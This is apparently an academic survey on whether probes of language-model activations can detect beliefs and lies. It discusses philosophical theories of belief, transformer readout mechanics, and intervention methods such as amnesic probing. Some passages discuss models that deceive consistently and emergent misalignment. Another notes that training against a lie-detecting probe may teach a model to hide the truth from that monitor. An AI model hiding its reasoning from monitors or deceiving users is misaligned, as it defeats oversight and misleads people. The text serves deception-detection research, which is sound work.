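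Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended a closely related view, interpretationism. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's version, on which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended the alternative, representationalism, on which a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role.

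On Schwitzgebel's and Dennett's views, a model's beliefs depend on its overall dispositions, so no single feature is a belief. A probe can provide at most indirect evidence of belief, by detecting a feature that helps produce the relevant behaviour. A feature that the rest of the model doesn't use can't directly provide even that evidence. If two models are identical except that one has an extra truth feature that nothing depends on, they will behave alike on every input. They therefore have the same dispositions and, on these views, the same beliefs.

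The strength of the indirect evidence depends on how well a probe predicts behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this in models they had trained to play historical figures. When challenged, the models defended statements with probe scores one standard deviation below the average about 7% of the time, and statements with scores one standard deviation above it about 27% of the time. The average correlation was 0.21, so the score predicts what a model will defend, but only weakly.

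Behaviour also has a weakness as evidence of belief, because different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* illustrates this with a definition from Robert Stalnaker. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. Each definition relies on the other, so a model that denies that the Earth goes round the Sun might have a false belief and want to inform us, or a true belief and want to mislead us. More behaviour can help to distinguish these cases. If the model plans a space mission correctly, for instance, that suggests it has the true belief. But a careful deceiver would consistently act as if it had the false belief, which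 is why people want to look inside the model.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, because a small change of wording can produce very different behaviour. They suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that there might be one agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that says different things to different people. In the second case, the shifting answers are evidence of lying rather than of having no beliefs. Chalmers mentions another possibility, which Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing". A person who has read that a bridge is closed but keeps driving towards it neither clearly believes nor clearly fails to believe that it is closed. A model whose answer depends on the prompt may be in a similar condition.

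### Interpreting mechanisms and interpreting behaviour

Chalmers's programme, propositional interpretability, aims to work out a system's attitudes from facts about its computation. He contrasts Davidson, who allowed someone interpreting a stranger only facts about behaviour, with David Lewis, who allowed all the physical facts, including those about the brain. Researchers who study language models are in something like Lewis's position, since they can inspect the network's internals. The long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

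Probes fall well short of this. Each one tests for a proposition or property that the researcher has chosen in advance, and it is unclear how to extend the method from beliefs to goals. Chalmers also distinguishes active judgments, which he expects to find in activations, from standing beliefs, which he expects to find in weights. You have the standing belief that Paris is the capital of France even while you are asleep. A probe on activations might detect a model's judgment that Paris is the capital, but there are no activations to probe while the model is idle.

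Chalmers is willing to use a broader category of "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can have these, since it represents the current temperature and has a target. Using this category avoids some disputes about what really counts as belief, but it also makes the result less relevant to lying, because a thermostat that displays the wrong temperature has not lied.

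Friedman and Duede argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that probes are too crude to identify beliefs. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and build her whole case on it, without believing it. What she accepts guides what she says, fits with her other claims and applies across many subjects, so it could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Friedman and Duede say that philosophers tell the two apart by varying the circumstances. A belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. Training a probe on a list of true and false sentences does not test for these differences.

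Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues argued that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Biologists first had to observe that birds fly by flapping their wings, and could then ask how feathers contribute. Friedman and Duede would likewise start with what models do across many kinds of conversation, with different prompts, tools and histories.

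The objection is strong against a probe used on its own, but it doesn't show that researchers should stop studying a model's internals. They can record a truth feature while they vary the stakes and the evidence, and check whether it changes with the stakes or with the evidence. Friedman and Duede describe designing such a dataset as a research task rather than an impossibility, and Chalmers counts inputs and outputs among the facts that an interpreter should use. The two programmes differ mostly over where to begin. Neither is enough on its own for lie detection, because researchers can't easily expose a consistent deceiver from behaviour alone, or use a probe alone to distinguish what a model believes from what it merely accepts.

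### The model or the character it plays?

All of this assumes that we know whose belief we are looking for. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes Roberta, who plays the Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons with a friend. Roberta wants to keep up the pretence and have a good time, and her beliefs about how the Queen would behave guide what she says. The Queen's beliefs and desires are quite different. When Roberta says in character that the dungeon is full of gold, nobody thinks she believes it.

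A language model that plays an ancient astronomer might resemble Roberta, keeping a modern view of the solar system while it plays the role. Some of the results from Sturgeon and colleagues fit this picture. After simple training on in-character answers, the model defended its character's correct claims 64.9% of the time, far more often than it defended the character's errors. It often withdrew an error while still speaking as the character, as if the role did not require it to defend the error.

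The picture fits less well after the model was trained more thoroughly in a character's outlook. It then reasoned from the character's errors 70% of the time, up from 35% after the simpler training, and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The direction that separated true statements from false ones had also shifted considerably, so a probe trained on the original model might not have measured the same thing in the new one.

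The largest shift came from training that was not meant to create a character. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in many other ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. On false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the perpetrators, the probe's scores rose 28% of the way from false to true, more than five times as much as after simple role-play training. The model defended false statements 56% of the time and true ones 35% of the time, and it reasoned from the false ones 82% of the time. These results make it harder to say that the model is only playing a character while believing otherwise, although the scores were still well below those of true statements.

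There may also be no player. If each conversation creates a separate agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, the astronomer could have beliefs of his own, and the modern view that a probe detects would not be one of them. The study of Anna's cup shows that models can track a person's beliefs separately from reality. They might use the same machinery to track a character's beliefs when they speak as that character, but Steele and colleagues did not test this.

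One way to look for a player behind a character is to find behaviour that the character's beliefs don't explain. Roberta, who plays the Queen, may steer her towards a quick victory because Roberta knows that her own last bus leaves at eleven. Similarly, a model playing the astronomer might deny that the Earth moves but, when asked for the date of an eclipse, use modern astronomy to calculate it without saying so. That would be a good reason to credit the model with a belief that its character lacks. If the modern view affected nothing the model did in the role, the truth feature would be dormant during the role, and any evidence for a hidden belief would have to come from the model's behaviour outside it.

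## What can read a feature inside a language model?

Under consumer theories, and most of the accounts of belief above, whether a feature counts as a belief depends on whether some part of the model uses it. Only a few kinds of component in a transformer could do so, and they all start by reading from the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a channel that does no processing of its own. Each component reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and writes to it by adding a result. Whether anything reads a feature therefore depends largely on these matrices.

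### How each component reads

An attention head multiplies the stream by three matrices. If h_i is the stream at position i, the head computes a query, a key and a value:

q_i = W_Q h_i,  k_i = W_K h_i,  v_i = W_V h_i

The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. A large dot product q_i·k_j gives the value v_j a large weight in the head's output at position i. A head could therefore read a truth feature in more than one way. If W_K responds to the feature, later positions might attend more to false statements than to true ones. If W_V responds to it, the head can copy the feature to a later position. Copying matters for lie detection because a truth feature usually appears at the end of a statement, while the model's answer may begin many tokens later.

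An MLP multiplies the stream at its own position by a matrix and then applies a non-linear function, so it can use information that a linear probe would miss. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic, with an MLP in place of the usual output matrix. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, but in some runs a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. So when a linear probe fails to find information, the model may still be able to use it.

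The output matrix, which comes last, takes the dot product of the final stream with a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores, called logits, determine the probability of each possible next token.

Later positions can read a feature only through attention or through the generated text. An attention head in layer 20 reads the stream as it enters that layer, so it can't respond to anything layer 25 writes. After the last attention module, no other position can read the stream. Suppose a truth feature first appears after that module, at the end of a statement in the middle of a prompt. It can affect only the prediction of the next word, which the program ignores because the prompt already supplies that word. The feature is dormant rather than unread, since it could affect the output if the text ended with the statement.

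A feature can also affect later steps through the generated text. If it changes which token the program picks, every layer can respond to that token at the next step. But the feature can change the token only if the output matrix or an earlier component reads it.

Ignoring normalisation, a direction in the residual stream is unread only if every later matrix that receives the stream maps that direction to zero.

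### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, (2, 1, t), where t is +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. Many current models rescale the stream before a component reads it, using root-mean-square normalisation. This divides the vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries:

√((2² + 1² + t²)/3) = √2

The divisor is the same in both cases because squaring removes the sign of t. A reader with weights (1, −1, 0) therefore returns (2 − 1)/√2, or about 0.707, whether the statement is true or false, even though a probe on the third number would be right every time.

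If the weights are changed to (1, −1, 0.5), the reader returns (1 + 0.5t)/√2, which is 1.061 for a true statement and 0.354 for a false one, so it now reads t. With a third weight of 0.001, it would still read t in the strict sense, but the outputs would be 0.708 and 0.706, and it is hard to see how the model could use so small a difference.

Whether the first reader responds to t also depends on the kind of normalisation. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.471 for (2, 1, 1) and 1.247 for (2, 1, −1). The reader with weights (1, −1, 0) therefore returns 2.121 for the first vector and 0.802 for the second, so it responds to t although its weight on t is zero. Root-mean-square normalisation would also make this reader respond to t if the model marked false statements with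 0 instead of −1, because the divisor would then differ between true and false statements.

Trained models contain features that work through this leak. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that write almost entirely to about a dozen directions, out of 768, that the output matrix nearly ignores. These neurons make the vector longer, so LayerNorm shrinks everything else in it. This moves the logits closer together and makes the model less confident, usually without changing its top prediction. Someone who checked only the output matrix would miss this effect and conclude that nothing reads the neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this explanation. Disabling three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium reduced the entropy of its predictions by over 3%, but had no effect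 in a version of the model retrained to work without LayerNorm.

### Where unread features come from

Many unread features are probably by-products of useful computations. A post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, describes a hypothetical MLP that receives a number x and has to output x². Each of its ten neurons computes a simple function of x, and the output weights combine these into a good approximation of x². Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space affects the output. A probe on the ten neurons could still easily decode the sign of x, although the output is the same for 3 and −3.

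The same post describes activations that carry patterns in the data that the model never learned to use. Suppose a model receives pairs of numbers (x, y) that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats x and y as unrelated. The curve will still show up in its activations. A truth feature could arise this way if true and false statements differ in some regular way that shows up in the activations but doesn't affect the model's predictions.

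Other features are left over from earlier processing, such as one that helped layer 5 work out what a pronoun refers to. It is unclear how many of these survive, because space in the residual stream is scarce. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They found hints that some neurons and attention heads delete old information by writing its negative, though perhaps only in some circumstances.

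Finally, training can remove a feature's reader. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports something close to this in activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. After further fine-tuning, a concept could remain decodable inside an oracle while the oracle's learned way of reading activations suppressed it. But the mechanism that suppresses a concept could itself depend on the concept's feature, so the feature may still have a reader.

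### How common are they?

Inside an MLP, the next matrix must leave some directions unread, because it maps the vector to one with fewer dimensions. Some of these unread directions carry information. Makelov and colleagues examined a direction in an MLP of GPT-2 Small that related to which of two names came first in a sentence. They split it into a part that the next matrix reads and a part that it maps to zero. The unread part distinguished the two orders better than the read part did, but changing the unread part alone did not affect the model's answers.

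By contrast, Makelov and colleagues found no direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream after layer 8 that every later component ignores. The query matrices of the remaining attention heads alone cover all 768 dimensions. Most truth probes read the residual stream, so a truth feature that nothing reads is probably less common than the algebra of a single matrix suggests. Researchers are more likely to find a truth feature whose effects are very weak or unrelated to truth.

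Several studies measure how much of the stream matters to the output, but none counts unread features. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, a 2024 study of the LLaMA2 models, suggests that some layers may use the stream at less than full capacity. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild an activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Researchers normally train these networks to reproduce the activation itself, but Braun's team also trained some to preserve the model's output and its activations in later layers.

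At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, the ordinary autoencoder used about 69 active features per token, drawn from 26,000 that were ever active. The version that preserved the output and later activations did slightly less damage to the model's predictions with 37 features per token, drawn from 15,000. Much of what the ordinary autoencoder captured was therefore unimportant for predicting text. But the difference of 11,000 doesn't measure how many features were unread, because ordinary autoencoders also tend to split one feature into many similar ones.

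A feature can account for much of the variation in a model's activations and still make very little difference to what the model does. Braun and colleagues also give an example of this from just before layer 10. They took the direction along which the activations varied most and, at every position except the first, replaced its value with values from other texts. The model's output hardly changed, and it changed less than when they did the same to any of the next 29 directions. The ordinary autoencoder had a cluster of 593 features related to this direction, while the version that preserved the output had two. Something in the model may still read the direction at the first position, because the second autoencoder reproduced it almost perfectly there.

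A more direct approach is to remove every direction that has no influence on later layers and count the rest. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Local Interaction Basis* by calculating how sensitive each layer is to every direction in the layer before it. Their method isolated the relevant features in two small networks, one for modular addition and one for classifying images. It did not substantially improve results on language models, so it has not produced a reliable count for them.

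Studies that compare a probe only with the output matrix can overstate how much information goes unread. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) defines D as the information about the correct next token that a linear probe finds at a layer, U as the information that the model's own output matrix extracts there, and D − U as a gap. It describes U as what the model "puts to use". In the middle of a network, however, attention heads and MLPs can still read what the output matrix cannot, so a large gap there doesn't show that any of the information goes unread.

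*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) shows how much such a measure could miss. In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, fewer than 20 effective dimensions of the residual stream were closely tied to the next token when the prompt called for a one-word answer. The thousands of other dimensions were only weakly aligned with the output matrix, but the models still needed them to generate text. Among the directions tied to the next token, disturbing those that varied most changed the output at once, while disturbing the next group changed it several tokens later.

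The gap in accuracy between probes and models' answers may also shrink as models grow. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tested 16 models on questions about spelling, such as a word's last letter. In the largest models, a probe was 99% to 100% accurate on last letters, and the models' answers matched that accuracy. Smaller models had larger gaps, but some of their errors may have come from trouble with the answer format rather than a failure to read the information.

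### Can training give a feature a function?

Consumer theories require a feature to have both a reader and a function that comes from past selection or learning. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss and adjusts the weight accordingly, whereas natural selection selects among competing variants. The result still meets the function requirement, since the weights that write a feature have their present values partly because of how the feature's readers used it.

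The earlier gradient calculation for a single matrix extends to the whole stream. Let c be the amount of feature v in the stream. If later components read the stream through matrices W₁, W₂ and so on, then, leaving out normalisation,

∂L/∂c = g₁·W₁v + g₂·W₂v + …

where L is the loss and each g measures how the loss responds to what that component receives. If every W maps v to zero, no gradient reaches the earlier weights through the feature, and training does not select it for its effects. Normalisation adds a complication. In the worked example, the size of t affects the divisor, so training could make t larger or smaller even for the reader with zero weight on it. But it would push the size in the same direction for true and false statements, and so would not select t for tracking the truth.

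An unread feature can still change during training. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales the gradient separately for each weight, which can alter c as a side effect. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step unless the gradient counteracts it. If each step removes one part in 100,000, a weight that receives no gradient falls to about 37% of its original size after 100,000 steps. Weight decay should therefore gradually remove an unread feature from the residual stream if the weights that write it do nothing else. It can't easily remove the by-products inside an MLP, because the neurons that produce them also produce outputs the model uses.

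A reader may also use a feature that developed for another purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways a feature at one position can help with later predictions. In "pre-caching", training shapes the feature for later use, with no benefit to the current prediction. In "breadcrumbs", the features that best serve the current prediction are also the ones later positions need. To separate the two, they trained models without letting gradients flow back to earlier positions. They found clear pre-caching in an artificial task, but ordinary language modelling looked more like breadcrumbs, with pre-caching increasing in larger models.

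The difference matters on Millikan's account, which requires a producer and a reader that selection has shaped to work together. A truth feature that training pre-cached for a later answer fits that description well. A breadcrumb fits less well, because the feature would be there even without its later reader. It could still have a function because it affects the current prediction, but its content might then be about the text rather than the world.

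### When reinforcement learning follows pretraining

Developers usually train a model to predict text first and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In its simplest form, the second stage changes the weights in proportion to

R × ∇ log P(answer)

where R is the reward. An unread feature has no effect on P(answer), so this gradient does not reach it either. Reinforcement learning can, however, give an old feature a new reader.

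Suppose pretraining produced a truth feature because it helped to predict text, and raters then rewarded the model for denying certain unwelcome facts. The model could earn that reward by developing a reader that responds to "true" with a denial. This reader works only when the feature is accurate, so on a consumer theory its success supports the claim that the feature means "true", even though the model's answers are false. If raters instead rewarded whatever they found plausible, a reader would do best with a feature that tracked plausibility, and training might gradually turn the truth feature into a plausibility feature.

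Reinforcement learning could also remove a reader and leave the feature behind. This may explain why the truth feature in the reward-trained Gemma model from *The Truth Was Never Gone* was decodable but barely affected the model's answers. If the feature had a function from pretraining, it might keep that function for a while after losing its reader. Theories that rely on recent selection leave open how many training steps count as recent, and reinforcement learning is often much shorter than pretraining.

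There is some weak evidence that post-training (the stages after pretraining) moves more of the decodable information into directions that affect the answer tokens. *Character Information in Language Models* found a pattern consistent with this, but all the post-trained models in the comparison came from two families, Qwen3 and Phi-4, so the pattern could reflect some other difference between families.

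### Probes, monitors and future readers

Like a reader inside the model, a researcher's probe multiplies an activation by weights. But the probe sends its result to a researcher's computer, whereas an attention head or MLP adds its result to the residual stream, where it can affect the model's next word. If the researcher and the model together count as a system that reads the feature, then a tree and the person who counts its rings also count as a system that reads the rings.

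A monitor that a company deploys with its model is a harder case. Suppose a probe scores every draft answer and the company's software withholds those that look like lies. What users see depends on the truth feature, so the product as a whole reads the feature even if the model alone does not. That seems relevant to whether the product misleads its users, but it doesn't affect whether the model lied in a draft, because the monitor acts only after the model has written it.

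The answer changes if the monitor's result returns to the model. The software might add a note to the text saying that the last answer scored as false, and the model might then correct itself. Its later words would depend on the feature through the monitor, much as they can depend on earlier features through generated text. It would be arbitrary to deny that the combined system has a reader just because part of the loop runs on separate software. But the model's original answer would still not depend on the feature.

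Monitors can also influence training. If developers add a penalty for high probe scores and differentiate that penalty, the gradient runs through the probe's weights and reaches the feature directly. Training then selects the feature for its effect on the monitor, and may teach the model to hide the truth from the probe. If developers instead only subtract the penalty from the reward R, the gradient still runs through the probability of the answer. Training then favours answers that happen to come with low scores, but doesn't directly change a feature that has no effect on the answer.

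The last candidate is a reader that further training could create. In the worked example, changing one weight from 0 to 0.5 creates a reader without altering the stream, and fine-tuning could do the same in a real model. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) describes models whose activations carried information about geometric relations that was often missing from their answers. Correcting for the models' preference for certain answer words closed only part of the gap. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additions to the existing weights, improved the answers substantially. The paper warns that LoRA can change the representations as well as how the model reads them, so the improvement does not prove that the models lacked only a reader. A cleaner test would freeze everything up to the feature and train only the layers after it.

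If possible future readers counted, requiring a reader would rule out almost nothing, because developers could give any feature that a linear probe can decode a reader by building the probe's weights into the model. Prompts, however, don't change the weights. If a new question or a few worked examples make a model's answer depend on a truth feature, the model already had a reader for that feature, and the feature was dormant.

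## How can one test whether a model uses a feature?

A model's weights show which components respond to a feature, but not whether that response affects what the model does. To find out, researchers usually change the feature during a run and see what happens to the output. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out what such an experiment must establish to support a claim about representation.

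### Harding's three criteria

Harding splits a model in two at some layer. The upstream system turns an input into an activation h, and the downstream system turns h into an output. On her account, the activations at that layer represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform some task, and an activation could misrepresent the property.

A successful probe is enough to meet the information criterion, because a low loss guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information between h and the property. Testing the use criterion requires an intervention. Researchers can reduce the information that h carries about the property while leaving everything else in h unchanged. If the model then performs the task worse, it was using that information.

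A model's later layers can use information only if it is in a form they can decode, and nobody knows how they decode it. Researchers can list every multiplication these layers perform, but they learn very little from the list about how the layers handle a property such as truth. The layers process many properties at once, and there may be no step at which they represent truth separately, so researchers may not be able to alter it on its own.

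Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins. She considers all the successful probes that might plausibly resemble the downstream system's own decoding. If that system were linear, for example, only linear probes would qualify. (She regards the general question of which probes qualify as open.) An intervention a reduces the information if it makes every qualifying probe g less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

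H is the entropy of the probe's prediction. If a probe gave "true" a probability of 0.95 before the intervention and 0.6 afterwards, the entropy would rise from 0.29 to 0.97 bits. To check that everything else stays the same, Harding asks that probes for any other property Y give almost the same predictions before and after:

D_KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

D_KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Nobody can train every probe for every property, so real experiments only approximate these conditions. Harding accepts that this makes representation a matter of degree.

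Her example of misrepresentation involves BERT, an early language model from Google. Suppose BERT labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher could change the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then becomes more likely to label the sentence grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

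The test for use needs adjusting for models that lie. A model that always asserts the opposite of what its truth feature indicates still uses the feature, but removing the feature would make the model guess, raising its share of true answers from 0% to about 50%. For truth features, a better test is whether the answers change in the way the feature's content predicts.

### Removing, swapping and adding

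To remove a direction v of length 1 from an activation, researchers subtract the activation's position along it:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), then v·h = 2.6 and h′ = h − (v·h)v = (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along v. To remove several perpendicular directions together, researchers make their unit vectors the columns of a matrix V and compute h′ = h − VVᵀh. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports removing directions that distinguish "does A cause B?" from "does B cause A?" in this way.

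Swapping, usually called activation patching, needs two runs. Researchers save an activation from input A and insert it while the model processes input B. They can swap the whole activation or only its position along one direction:

h′_B = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

One can run the model on a true statement A, then on a false statement B, and replace the position of B's activation along v with A's, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Unlike removing v, this uses a position that occurs naturally. If true statements sat at 5 along v and false ones at 3, removing v would put both at 0, a position that may never occur in the model's normal activations. However, Harding points out that swapping works best with inputs that differ in only one property, and that it assumes the model represented that property correctly in the first run.

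Finally, researchers can add a direction, which they often call steering:

h′ = h + α(μ_true − μ_false)

The two μs are the average activations for true and false statements. With α = 1, the change would move the average activation for false statements exactly to the average for true ones, and a larger α would move it further. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) cite experiments that multiplied a feature's value by as much as 15. They also show that several common interventions produce activations unlike any that arise naturally.

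Removing a feature tests whether the model needs it to produce its output. Adding a direction tests only the weaker claim that the direction can influence the output.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of whether a model uses the information that can be decoded from it. They trained a linear probe to predict a linguistic property from BERT's last layer, then removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes on what was left until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Before the removals, BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy.

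| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes decoded the starts and ends of phrases better than grammatical roles, yet removing the information about phrase boundaries did not hurt BERT's performance on the task. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance to the task (p = 0.871). A sample of six could reveal only a very strong correlation, but phrase boundaries are a clear case of information that BERT carried and did not need for the task.

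BERT may still use that information. In these runs, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last.

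The large effects are less reliable evidence that BERT uses a property. To erase grammatical roles, the researchers removed 738 directions from activations with 768 dimensions, so it is unsurprising that little of BERT's ability survived. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. For two of them, the original method did less damage than removing the same number of random directions.

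They then tried Mean Projection, which removes one direction per label: the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the rest. Removing grammatical roles this way took only 41 directions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% when random directions were removed. BERT did use grammatical roles, but its performance depended on them much less than the original experiment suggested.

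### Why a used feature can look unused

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (t, t), where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and suppose later layers read only the second number. A probe on the first number is always right. Removing the probe's direction, (1, 0), leaves (0, t) and does not change the model's behavior. Adding any multiple of (1, 0) has no effect either. An experimenter might conclude that the model does not use the statement's truth value, even though its behavior depends entirely on that value.

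Training a second probe on (0, t) would show that the removal in this example was incomplete. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends this check in its title and warns in its subtitle that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". The choice of direction also matters. The difference between the average true and false activations is (2, 2), and removing that direction would erase both copies. Even a linear method that removes everything linear probes can detect may leave information that a non-linear probe, or a non-linear part of the model, can recover.

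In a real model, a probe's direction may overlap only slightly with the directions the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* reports that only two of the 16 dictionary features most closely aligned with a truth probe were among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. A mediocre probe makes the problem worse. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports removing directions associated with giving in and changing an answer in three models. Removing the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 did not change behaviour, even though the weaker probe had clearly beaten a chance baseline. Removing the direction with a score of 0.778 reduced answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but when removing a weak probe's direction has no effect, the reason may be that the probe is poor,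 not that the model doesn't use the feature.

Other components can also compensate for what an experimenter removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents cases in which disabling one attention layer causes another to compensate, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same for many individual attention heads in later layers. The repair is usually imperfect, so a sensitive measurement may still detect some effect. In a preliminary check, *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that removing a single feature rarely changed behaviour already known to depend on it. Adding a direction is less vulnerable to this problem, because backup copies don't cancel an added signal. Harding suggests looking at the prediction implied by each later layer in turn, which might show an effect before other components hide it.

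### Why an unused feature can look used

Removing a feature can damage unrelated information that happens to lie along the same direction. The model's performance then falls, and the feature gets the blame. More thorough removal tends to make this worse, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures the trade-off with two scores between 0 and 1: completeness, C, for how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity, S, for how well it preserves others. Reliability is their harmonic mean:

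R = 2CS/(C + S)

An intervention with C = 0.9 and S = 0.3 has a reliability of only 0.45. Doing nothing is perfectly selective and scores zero.

A basic control is to remove the same number of random directions, which shows how much harm any change of that size causes. Researchers should also check that the model still produces sensible output. *Decodability is Not Causality* interpreted a changed answer only if the model still replied with a valid "True" or "False".

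A stranger error arises when an intervention wakes a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so the output always equals the input. Nothing reads h₁. The output would respond to h₂, but h₂ is always 0, so h₃ does all the work. Now run the network on x = 1 and swap in the activation from a run on x = 5, but only along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. It looks as if v carries the input. In fact, v combines an unread feature, which differs between the runs, with a pathway that no ordinary input activates.

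Makelov and colleagues believe that the name-order direction they found in an MLP of GPT-2 Small is a real case of this. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" as the next word. The researchers looked for the direction that most strongly reversed this preference when they swapped its value between sentences with the names in opposite orders. Swapping it reduced the preference by 46.7% on average, but by only 13.5% once they removed the part of the direction that the rest of the model does not read. Swapping the MLP's entire activation made the preference slightly stronger, which suggests that the MLP does not normally carry this information.

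Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the same test also rejects genuine directions. In the small network, h₃ carries the signal. Yet removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that the output weights map to zero leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. The misleading direction keeps 40%, so the test ranks it above the genuine one. Rescaling what remains to length 1, as Makelov's team did, restores the full effect of both, and the test still doesn't distinguish them. Makelov's team had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in so small a network, since one can redescribe its hidden layer so that the directions exchange roles. They think it is real in a transformer, where the redescription would have to mix separate components.

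The two teams also disagree about whether the GPT-2 effect is large enough to matter. The swap changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov's team had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share one signal, so three with effects this size could together change the answer reliably.

More recent evidence suggests that the danger is real but depends heavily on how researchers find the direction. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every test prompt. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". An optimiser searched for the most effective direction on this task. For three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of the optimiser's successes ran mainly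 through the planted pathways.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions seemed to rely on abnormal activity in later layers. But the check behind this figure could detect only neurons outside their usual range. It missed at least 97% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. A truth probe is trained on labels and isn't rewarded for changing the model's output, so its direction seems less likely to work through abnormal activity than a direction optimised for its effect on that output.

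### Counting objects in images

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared probes with interventions in a vision transformer they had trained to count up to ten black shapes. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the whole image for the final answer.

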